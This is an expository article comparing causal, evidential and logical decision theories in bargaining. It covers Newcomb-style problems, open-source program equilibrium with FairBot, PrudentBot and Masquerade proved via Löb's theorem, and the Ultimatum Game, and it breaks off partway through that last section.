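# Bargaining between agents that predict each other: what logical decision theories can do that causal decision theory cannot

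## Bargaining problems and the decision theories that face them

In a bargaining problem, two or more parties could all gain from a deal but prefer different deals. Economists usually study parties who learn about each other through offers and refusals. Some parties can also predict each other, because they know each other's habits of thought, run the same software or can read each other's source code. The result of their negotiation depends heavily on each one's decision theory, the rule that turns its beliefs and preferences into a choice.

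The usual rule in economics is causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Its long-standing rival in philosophy is evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given what it already knows. Since 2009, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the online forum Less Wrong have developed a newer family, the logical decision theories (LDT). An LDT agent treats its decision as the output of an algorithm that others may also compute or predict. It can choose a policy, a rule covering everything the other side might do, and take into account that the other side may foresee that policy and respond to it.

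### One car, one buyer

*Ultimatum Game*, a wiki article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a town with one used car for sale and one person who wants it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. A sale creates a surplus of $3,000, and the price determines how they divide it. The seller gains $1 at a price of $5,001 and $2,999 at a price of $7,999. If they cannot agree, the seller keeps the car, the buyer keeps the money, and neither gains anything. Game theorists call this the disagreement outcome.

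Every certain sale between $5,000 and $8,000 lies on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A failed negotiation lies inside the boundary, and so does a sale that might fall through. A 50% chance of a sale at $6,500 gives each side an expected gain of $750, but both would prefer the same sale for certain. Using data on bargaining at used-car auctions, VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* estimates that 17–24% of negotiations end without a sale although both sides could have gained, and that 12–23% of the possible gains are lost.

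Standard game theory does not determine a price. Its main concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose the seller secretly writes down the lowest price they will take and the buyer the highest they will pay, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's. If both write $6,500, neither can gain by writing something else, because demanding more would prevent the sale and conceding more would get them a worse price. The same holds if both write $5,300 or both write $7,900. There is even an equilibrium with no sale, in which the seller writes $9,000 and the buyer $4,000, since either would have to trade at a loss to meet the other's number.

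Splitting the gain evenly is a natural solution, but it requires a further principle to specify what should be equal. An even split in dollars gives a price of $6,500. Decision theorists, however, describe preferences with utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers one gamble to another, and different people's utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of the buyer's utilities by five changes none of the buyer's choices, but it does change which price gives both sides equal gains in utility. If each dollar of gain counts as one unit for the seller and five for the buyer, that price is $7,500.

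The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains over the disagreement outcome. Rescaling either side's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so it does not change the solution. The Shapley value, which Yudkowsky mentions as a candidate for the fair division, gives each party the average amount it adds to the total over all the orders in which the parties could join. Neither the buyer nor the seller creates any surplus alone, so each receives half the surplus, $1,500.

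If both sides value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash solution and the Shapley value both give $6,500. They differ if the buyer dislikes risk. For example, if the buyer's utility is the square root of the dollars gained, the Nash solution rises to $7,000, while the Shapley value, calculated in dollars, stays at $6,500. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about which division is fair. An agent's fair point is the outcome on the Pareto boundary that it considers the right division.

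### Where each theory puts the prediction

The dispute over how to act when someone has predicted you began with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyses a version in which her predictions are right 99% of the time.

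A causal agent treats the prediction as already fixed. Let *p* be its probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor has nearly always foreseen this and left box B empty.

An evidential agent treats its act as evidence about the prediction. Conditional on its taking only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Conditional on its taking both, the chance of the million is 1% and the expected payoff is $11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

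Logical agents also take one box, but for a different reason. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states their common principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." A reliable predictor must have some model of how the agent decides. The model and the agent reach the same answer for the same reason that two working calculators on opposite sides of the world agree about 6288 + 1048. In functional decision theory (FDT), the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent compares possible outputs of its own decision procedure and treats the prediction as varying with the output. No signal has to travel back in time. The expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as for the evidential agent.

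EDT and the logical theories lead to different choices when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among non-carriers. An agent that applies the simple evidential rule avoids gum, because chewing would be evidence that it carries the gene. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has that evidence. Causal and logical agents chew, since the gene contains no model of their reasoning.

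The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same issue in a setting closer to bargaining. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent plays against an exact psychological copy in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

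The causal agent holds the copy's choice fixed, sees that defecting earns an extra $1,000 either way, and defects. The copy does the same, so each gets $1,000. The Less Wrong primer *Decision Theories* (2012) points out that the causal agent defects even when it can prove that the two choices will be identical. The logical agent reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so it cooperates. The evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed, but exact copies cannot choose differently.

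Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's predictor merely pays people to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that she pays for a predicted choice, whatever reasoning led to it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal agent warned in advance would choose to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it. The matter remains unsettled. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong and why it struggles for acceptance in academic philosophy.

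FDT also has a gap that its proponents acknowledge. If an algorithm outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "accept" contradicts logic, and nobody has a general method for working out what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on the algorithm's output. This map is easy to draw when the other party is an exact copy of the agent, but drawing it may be the hardest part of the problem when the other party is a human buyer or an unfamiliar program.

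### Deciding before or after the evidence

Logical decision theories differ on how an agent should treat what it has already observed. This matters a great deal in bargaining, because an agent that answers an offer has already heard it.

An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky published in 2010, first updates its beliefs on everything it has observed, then chooses as if setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm is computed or predicted. Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai modeled the world as a program that contains the agent's own code. The agent chooses its output by the logical consequences throughout that program, without first discarding the branches that its observations rule out. In the developed form of UDT, the agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.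 According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, a TDT agent does what it would have committed to given all its observations, while a UDT agent does what it would have committed to without any of them.

To compare the theories' exact rules, let *V* be the value of the outcome, *a* an act, *x* what the agent has observed, and E[*V* | …] the expected value of *V* given what follows the bar. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and changes only what depends on it.

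- CDT maximises E[*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*].
- EDT maximises E[*V* | act = *a*, observation = *x*].
- TDT maximises E[*V* | do(output = *a*), observation = *x*].
- FDT maximises E[*V* | do(output on observing *x* = *a*)].
- UDT finds the policy π that maximises E[*V* | policy = π], and then performs π(*x*).

In the first three rules, the agent conditions on *x*. An FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing, so in this respect FDT is like UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that selects whole policies.

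The thought experiment Counterfactual Mugging isolates the difference between TDT and UDT. Yudkowsky (2009) gives this version in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $1,000. On tails, she gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $1,000. The TDT agent refuses because it has updated on heads, while the UDT agent pays.

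| Theory | How the agent treats the other party's prediction | Newcomb's problem | Against an exact copy | Counterfactual Mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | As a fixed fact | Takes both boxes | Defects | Refuses |
| EDT | As something its act is evidence about | Takes one box | Cooperates | Refuses |
| TDT | As dependent on its algorithm's output, given what it has seen | Takes one box | Cooperates | Refuses |
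| FDT | As dependent on its algorithm's output, including in cases it now knows did not occur | Takes one box | Cooperates | Pays |
| UDT | As dependent on its policy, judged before any observation | Takes one box | Cooperates | Pays |

Choosing a whole policy also has an advantage over choosing each act separately from the same prior beliefs, as Dai's original version did. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example where an agent sees how a coin landed and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have picked the same amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that optimises one act at a time may pick $10 if it expects that it would have picked $10 after the other result, while an agent that compares whole policies always picks $20.

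Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, applies the same point to a bargain. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If being left behind costs $1,000,000, the expected cost is $10,990 for a policy of paying and $990,000 for a policy of not paying. Causal and evidential agents, once safe in the city, see no reason to pay. The driver can tell, so she usually leaves them. FDT and UDT agents pay and get the ride. Yudkowsky counted this case among TDT's successes in 2009, but the definition above does not support that, because a passenger who updates on having arrived has nothing left to gain by paying.

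The seller of the car is in the same position once the buyer has offered $5,300. A seller who takes the offer as given compares a $300 gain with nothing and accepts. An updateless seller asks which policy for answering offers would have led to the best results, including the policy's effect on the offer itself. This difference is why, when two players divide $10, a causal responder gets $1 and an updateless responder facing a causal proposer gets $9.

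### Stubborn and flexible opponents

Whether such a policy benefits the seller depends on the buyer. A stubborn opponent makes the same demand whatever it expects you to do. If a stubborn buyer will pay no more than $5,300, refusing that price costs the seller $300 and gains nothing. A flexible opponent bases its demand on its prediction of your policy. A flexible buyer offers $5,300 to a seller who would take it and $6,500 to a seller who would refuse anything less.

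The offer of $5,300 looks the same in both cases, and a bargainer has a motive to appear stubborn or to become so. This is because, as the forum essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains, a party that waits to learn the other's demand before fixing its own gives up the chance to influence the bargain. A buyer who made themselves stubborn because they expected the seller to give way was still flexible when they made that choice.

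A further difficulty arises when both parties are flexible. In his 2009 post, Yudkowsky wrote that his theory worked only when the other party's behaviour depended solely on the agent's own choice. This covers the driver in the desert, but not a buyer whose offer depends on how the seller's answer depends on that offer. Yudkowsky knew of no general way to stop this regress. Symmetry stops it for two copies of an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a buyer and a seller who want different prices lack that symmetry.

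All of this assumes that each side can predict the other to some extent. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) observe that real agents normally have some information from outside the game, and that applications of game theory often neglect it. In their paper, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, programs reach deals by proving theorems about each other's code.

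The predictions need not be very accurate. With the payoffs above, taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and the same threshold applies to cooperating with an imperfect copy. In the car example, suppose the seller refuses any offer below $6,500. With probability *r*, the buyer recognises this policy and offers $6,500, and otherwise the buyer offers $5,300. The policy earns the seller an expected *r* × $1,500, while accepting any offer earns a certain $300, so refusing low offers is better when *r* exceeds 20%.

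When *r* is zero, the policy earns nothing, and the seller would do better to take the $300. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act whenever the agent's choice causes everything that varies with it. A seller whom nobody can predict must rely instead on reputation, contracts and visible commitments, which work by causing the buyer to learn something before making an offer.

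## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move, so neither side has to guess how the other reasons. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is the disagreement outcome, because a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does.

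Several researchers came upon this setting independently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that in the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore considered players that exchange their code, although he rejected cooperation as irrational. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described such a program again and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because each earns 2, and a player who submitted anything else would face a defector and earn at most 1.

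CliqueBot is brittle. One extra space in either program ends the cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", also ends it.

Programs of this kind can also enforce much more unequal deals. Suppose one program always cooperates and its partner cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the second expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If each program defects against anything other than its agreed partner, the first player still has no reason to switch, since it would then get at most 1. Tennenholtz showed more generally that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that are at least as good for each as what they would get if the other punished them.

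### Deals as conditional strategies

In 2012, a series of posts on Less Wrong described an attempt to write timeless decision theory as a program that could play any game of this kind. The program, X, receives the rules of the game and the source code of its opponent, Y. Its inference module deduces the outputs of other programs where it can.

The first version of X compares constant strategies. For each of its possible moves, X deduces how Y would respond to a simple program that always makes that move. X then makes the move whose program would earn the most. In Newcomb's problem, for example, Y is the predictor. X deduces that a program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000 and one that always takes both would get $1,000, so X takes one box. A predictor that can follow this reasoning predicts the choice and fills the box.

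X only has to work out what Y would do against a different program, which is a well-defined question. Unlike an FDT agent, X never has to suppose that its own algorithm outputs something other than what it does.

However, two copies of X defect against each other. X defects against a program that always cooperates, earning 3 instead of 2, and against a program that always defects, earning 1 instead of 0. When X faces a copy of itself, it deduces that the copy would also defect against both of these programs. Always cooperating would therefore earn 0 and always defecting would earn 1, so both copies defect. X can also fail in Newcomb's problem. A weak predictor might understand the two simple programs but not X, which is more complicated. X would then take one box and find it empty.

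The second version adds a check on the opponent's real behaviour. Before X imitates the best simple program, it tries to deduce what Y does against X itself. X imitates the program only if it would earn at least as much as the program does. Otherwise it plays a default move from a Nash equilibrium of the game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. X is then unexploitable in the sense that no opponent profits by pushing it below the disagreement outcome. Without the check, an opponent could cooperate with the simple programs that X considers and then defect against X. The check doesn't help two copies of X, because X still considers only constant strategies.

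The third version also considers conditional strategies. If Y has *m* possible moves and X has *n*, there are *n*ᵐ functions that assign one of X's moves to each of Y's, which gives 2² = 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each function, X considers a program that deduces Y's move and then makes the move the function assigns to it. Each function is a deal of the form "if I deduce that you do this, I do that".

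| Deal | Opponent's best reply | Payoff to the side offering the deal | Payoff to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever you do | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Defect whatever you do | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Do what you do | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of what you do | Defect | 0 | 3 |

X searches for the deal that would earn it the most against Y, which is in effect its offer. Y accepts if its code would make it do its part against X, and X can check this by deduction. If Y would not do its part, the check fails and X plays its default move, so Y gains nothing by cheating. Both programs work this out from the code they have read, without sending a message.

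When X meets a copy of itself, the best deal is "I do what you do". The copy would cooperate with a program that offered this deal, for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Each copy must then check that the other cooperates with it. But the other copy cooperates only if its own check succeeds, so the reasoning seems circular.

### How two programs can each wait for the other and still cooperate

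The same circularity arises with a simpler program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft that they always cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof.

The proof depends on Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about what programs do and about what it can itself prove. By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S.

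A consistent system of this kind cannot prove this conditional for every statement. If S is "0 = 1", the conditional means that the system never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove the conditional only for statements that it can prove themselves.

Mutual cooperation between two FairBots follows in a few steps:

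1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
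5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

The outcome is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only if it finds none. Oesterheld notes that the same argument would work with cooperation and defection swapped. Two programs that defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect.

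The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives a more intuitive argument for this result, using an idea from James Payor. In this argument, a player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player is then one that defects only if it cannot rule out that its opponent betrays it. If a fair player can prove that its opponent cooperates, it can rule out betrayal, so it cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. Two fair players who know this about each other can rule out betrayal, so both cooperate. This argument does not use Löb's theorem, although the theorem is still needed to prove that the new definition of a fair player is equivalent to the old one.

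### The flaw in the 2012 proof and its repair

The 2012 series used Löb's theorem in the same way. Each copy of X looks for a proof that the other's real move makes the deal worthwhile, and a proof that one check succeeds would imply that the other succeeds too. But this argument was mistaken, because each copy must first work out how every imagined program would fare against its opponent, and some of these results are too hard to deduce.

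The fourth deal in the table causes the trouble. AntiFairBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays FairBot, neither program can prove that the other cooperates, so FairBot defects and AntiFairBot cooperates. To establish this, an observer must know that both proof searches fail, which takes a stronger proof system than the programs use. If X must be stronger than the programs it analyses, two copies of X cannot both succeed.

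The author first thought the flaw was fatal, but later published a repaired program called Masquerade. One of its two changes is that it tries on only two "masks" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot (which always defects) and FairBot. This excludes AntiFairBot and similar programs.

Second, the new FairBot looks for proofs that its opponent defects as well as proofs that its opponent cooperates. It starts in Peano arithmetic (PA). If it finds neither kind of proof, it tries PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, then PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to a fixed limit. At each level it looks for cooperation first, so that two FairBots cooperate with each other. An observer can now predict that FairBot defects by finding the proof on which it acts, without having to show that a long search fails.

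Masquerade works out the payoff each mask would get against the opponent and selects the mask with the higher payoff. If that payoff is better than the payoff from mutual defection, Masquerade looks for a proof that the opponent would make the same move against Masquerade as against the mask. If it finds one, it makes the mask's move. In every other case it defects.

| Opponent | Payoff with the DefectBot mask | Payoff with the FairBot mask | What happens when Masquerade plays |
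|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| CooperateBot, which always cooperates | 3 | 2 | Masquerade defects and CooperateBot cooperates |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | Both cooperate |
| Masquerade | 1 | 2 | Both cooperate |

The result against FairBot is provable in PA+3. When two Masquerades play each other, each must first establish how the other treats both masks, so the proof requires PA+4. The author asked readers to look for remaining gaps and proposed a version for other games. In that version, the masks include every constant strategy and every deal that is better for both sides than a particular Nash equilibrium, which is the penalty for refusing the deal.

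### PrudentBot and the need to look at a third program

Barasz and colleagues made these ideas more rigorous by studying modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler programs. One modal agent, FairBot, does not need its opponent to have the same source code. Two versions can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it is unexploitable in the same sense as X.

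"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" criticizes FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, which gets it 2 when it could have had 3. The paper proposes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and can prove in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot.

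The second condition needs the stronger system for the same reason that the first version of the 2012 proof failed. To show that a FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that the FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. PA cannot prove this, because it cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. A version of PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would not cooperate with itself.

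Barasz and colleagues also show that a program of this type has to consider how its opponent treats some third program, as the 2012 method did by testing the opponent against imagined programs. A modal agent that looks only at how the opponent behaves towards it cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot once it has proved that it will cooperate with FairBot, because both then provably cooperate with it. It therefore cooperates with both.

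PrudentBot is not the best possible program. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. In general, for any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues think that programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they did not find a satisfactory definition of the best program based on this idea.

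### Programs with limited time

FairBot and PrudentBot, as described so far, may search through infinitely many proofs, but a usable program has to stop. Oesterheld recounts that Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches limited to proofs of a given length. Two programs with such limits still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

Critch (2022), with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, applied this approach to institutions that can see each other's operating procedures. Their main example is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with a limit on its proof search. They argue that some programs of this kind give others an incentive to cooperate and to be easy to read, but that game theorists still understand the setting poorly. One of the ten open problems they listed was what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot ("cooperate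 unless proof of defection").

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this match for a specific proof system. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever proof-length limit they share. The proof relies on the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. Because CupodBot cooperates by default, it misses out on mutual cooperation with a program that differs from it only in which move needs a proof.

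Duclaux and colleagues also formalised their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. As far as they know, this is the first such formalisation for programs with limited proof searches. The outcomes of some matches are still unknown because they depend on the length of the shortest proof that another search fails. A program with a limited search cannot move to a stronger system such as PA+1, and nobody knows whether the proof it needs would fit within its limit.

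Programs can avoid formal proofs by simulating each other. The obvious program runs its opponent and copies the result, but two such programs would call each other forever. Oesterheld (2019) solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and simulates its opponent the rest of the time. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that move. This takes about 1/ε steps on average, or roughly 100 if ε is 1%.

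DefectBot can exploit the program slightly, earning 1 + 2ε on average while the program earns 1 − ε, just below the disagreement outcome. As long as ε is below one half, DefectBot still earns less than the 2 that cooperation would have brought, so nobody gains by submitting it instead. Oesterheld has also shown that his program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, so the players do not need to agree on a method beforehand.

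The simple version fails with three or more players, because each program has to simulate several others and new simulations start faster than old ones end. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later solved this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers, with the first entries removed, so that all the simulations stop at the same entry. The method works best if the players share a source of randomness.

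Barasz and colleagues prove that this sort of cooperation is possible, but they leave open whether it is practical for real negotiators. They note that people can read each other only a little, and that even governments and companies, which may be closer to the model, do not exchange perfectly reliable source code.

### Why unconditional cooperators get nothing

Masquerade and PrudentBot both defect against CooperateBot, scoring 3 and leaving it with 0. They cooperate with FairBot only because FairBot's move depends on theirs. CooperateBot cooperates whatever they do, so a logical agent treats that move as fixed and defects, just as it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if someone had filled box B without making a prediction.

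Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host seriously ill, but it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Few people would feel obliged to spread the virus in return. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the host would have a reason to negotiate with it.

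An agent does have a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot if other opponents' moves depend on how it treats CooperateBot. Suppose a fraction *q* of its opponents are CooperateBots, and the rest cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 from every opponent. An agent that exploits CooperateBots earns 3 from them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2*q*. Cooperating with CooperateBots is therefore better if they make up less than half of the opponents.

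Oesterheld mentions a less direct version of this possibility, in which a player randomly submits either CooperateBot, or a program that tests how its opponent treats CooperateBot, or a program that tests how its opponent treats that second program, and so on. An opponent who knew this would have good reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. Oesterheld thinks such schemes are worth considering if the other program's author knows the research, but not if the author is careless.

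### Whether a causal agent could get the same deals

A defender of causal decision theory can accept everything up to this point. Submitting a program causes the other program to read it, so a causal agent takes that effect into account. Suppose the agent expects its opponent to submit PrudentBot with probability *p* and DefectBot otherwise. Submitting DefectBot earns 1 either way. Submitting PrudentBot earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, which is more whenever *p* is above zero. Program equilibrium is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs, and Tennenholtz did not need a new decision theory to define it.

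This reply works if the agent chooses its program before the other side reads it, the other side does read it, and the agent cannot switch programs afterwards. Under these conditions, a causal agent can get the same cooperation as a logical one.

However, a submitted program that itself applies causal decision theory will defect. It runs after the exchange of code is over, so it takes its opponent's move as fixed. FairBot finds no proof that the program cooperates, so it defects too. A causal agent that understood this would therefore submit a program that does not reason causally.

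A causal agent also cannot affect predictions that others have already made. If it can rewrite itself today, it has reason to become an agent that keeps deals with anyone who reads its code from now on. But it has no reason to keep deals with someone who studied its old code last week, because rewriting the code today cannot change what that person already predicted. A logical agent can make deals with both, provided the earlier reader could predict how it would decide.

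Causal agents may also fail to coordinate on cooperative programs. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium too, since no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. If two causal agents are each certain that the other will submit DefectBot, neither has a reason to submit anything else, even if they are exact copies. Two logical agents who know that they are copies would reason that they will submit the same program and choose one that cooperates with itself.

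David Gauthier made a similar case for choosing how one will decide in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted a straightforward maximizer, who always takes the act with the highest expected value, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps to a mutually beneficial joint strategy if others are likely enough to do so. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reconstructs the argument. Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and that another person is a constrained maximizer with probability *p*. With the payoffs above, a straightforward maximizer can expect 1, because others will see that person's disposition. A constrained maximizer can expect 1 + *p*. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to be a constrained maximizer and to act like one.

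The main objection is to the last step. Even if it is rational to have a disposition, the acts it produces may not all be rational. Once the other player has decided to cooperate, a constrained maximizer could still get 3 by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the same worry about any visible intention, since the other player has no obvious reason to expect someone to carry it out when they would do better by ignoring it.

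The objection has little force against a program, because its code settles what it will do and it cannot reconsider later. For an agent that still has a choice to make, a logical decision theorist can answer that the disposition and the act are not separate decisions, because both come from the algorithm that the other player has predicted. A causal decision theorist will reject this answer for the same reason they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

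Mintoff describes a second objection, which the later work on programs does resolve. If two constrained maximizers each cooperate only when they expect the other to cooperate, each may wait indefinitely for the other. Mintoff finds it circular to define constrained maximizers as people who cooperate with other constrained maximizers. FairBot has the same circularity, but Löb's theorem shows how it can reach cooperation by formal proof.

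The philosopher Peter Danielson developed Gauthier's idea using computer programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return but would defect if it defected. Like PrudentBot, it defects against unconditional cooperators, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with them.

### When each side has a different favourite deal

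Agreement is unusually easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, with the moves and payoffs above, mutual cooperation is the only pair of definite moves that both sides prefer to mutual defection. Two copies of the 2012 program therefore arrive at the same deal, and the only remaining question is whether each will keep it.

In most bargaining problems there are many such deals. The 2012 program considers the deals its opponent would accept from an imagined program and looks for the one that is best for itself. If the opponent does not agree to that deal, the program falls back on its default. According to a note on the original post, two such programs reach no deal if each prefers a different one, even if either would have compromised with a simpler opponent.

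In the used car example, a seller that reasoned this way might settle on $7,999, the most that a simple buyer would pay, while a buyer that reasoned the same way might settle on $5,001. Each would then check the other's actual behaviour and find that it did not match the deal, so the seller would keep the car and the $3,000 surplus would be lost. Barasz and colleagues list the same problem among their open questions. If FairBot and PrudentBot were extended to other games, the players could work out which deals they could enforce, but they would have no way to choose between them.

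## The Ultimatum Game played by causal and logical agents

In the Ultimatum Game, two people who will play only once have $10 to divide. The Proposer offers the Responder a share, which the Responder can accept or refuse. After a refusal, both get nothing. The game reduces the sale of the car to one offer and one answer. A seller whose buyer will not go above $5,300 is like a Responder who has been offered $1, since both would get a tenth of the gains.

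In the version below, offers are whole dollars from $1 to $9. Each player cares only about their own money, values every dollar equally, and can work out how the other player reasons.

### What each pair of players does

A causal Responder accepts $1, because refusing would only make it $1 poorer. An evidential Responder accepts too, since it has already seen the offer and refusing would not be evidence of a better one.

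Any Proposer that foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. Yudkowsky describes a logical Proposer that finds this offer by searching for proofs. It first looks for a proof that some offer earns it $10 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that some offer earns it $9 and finds one for offering $1.

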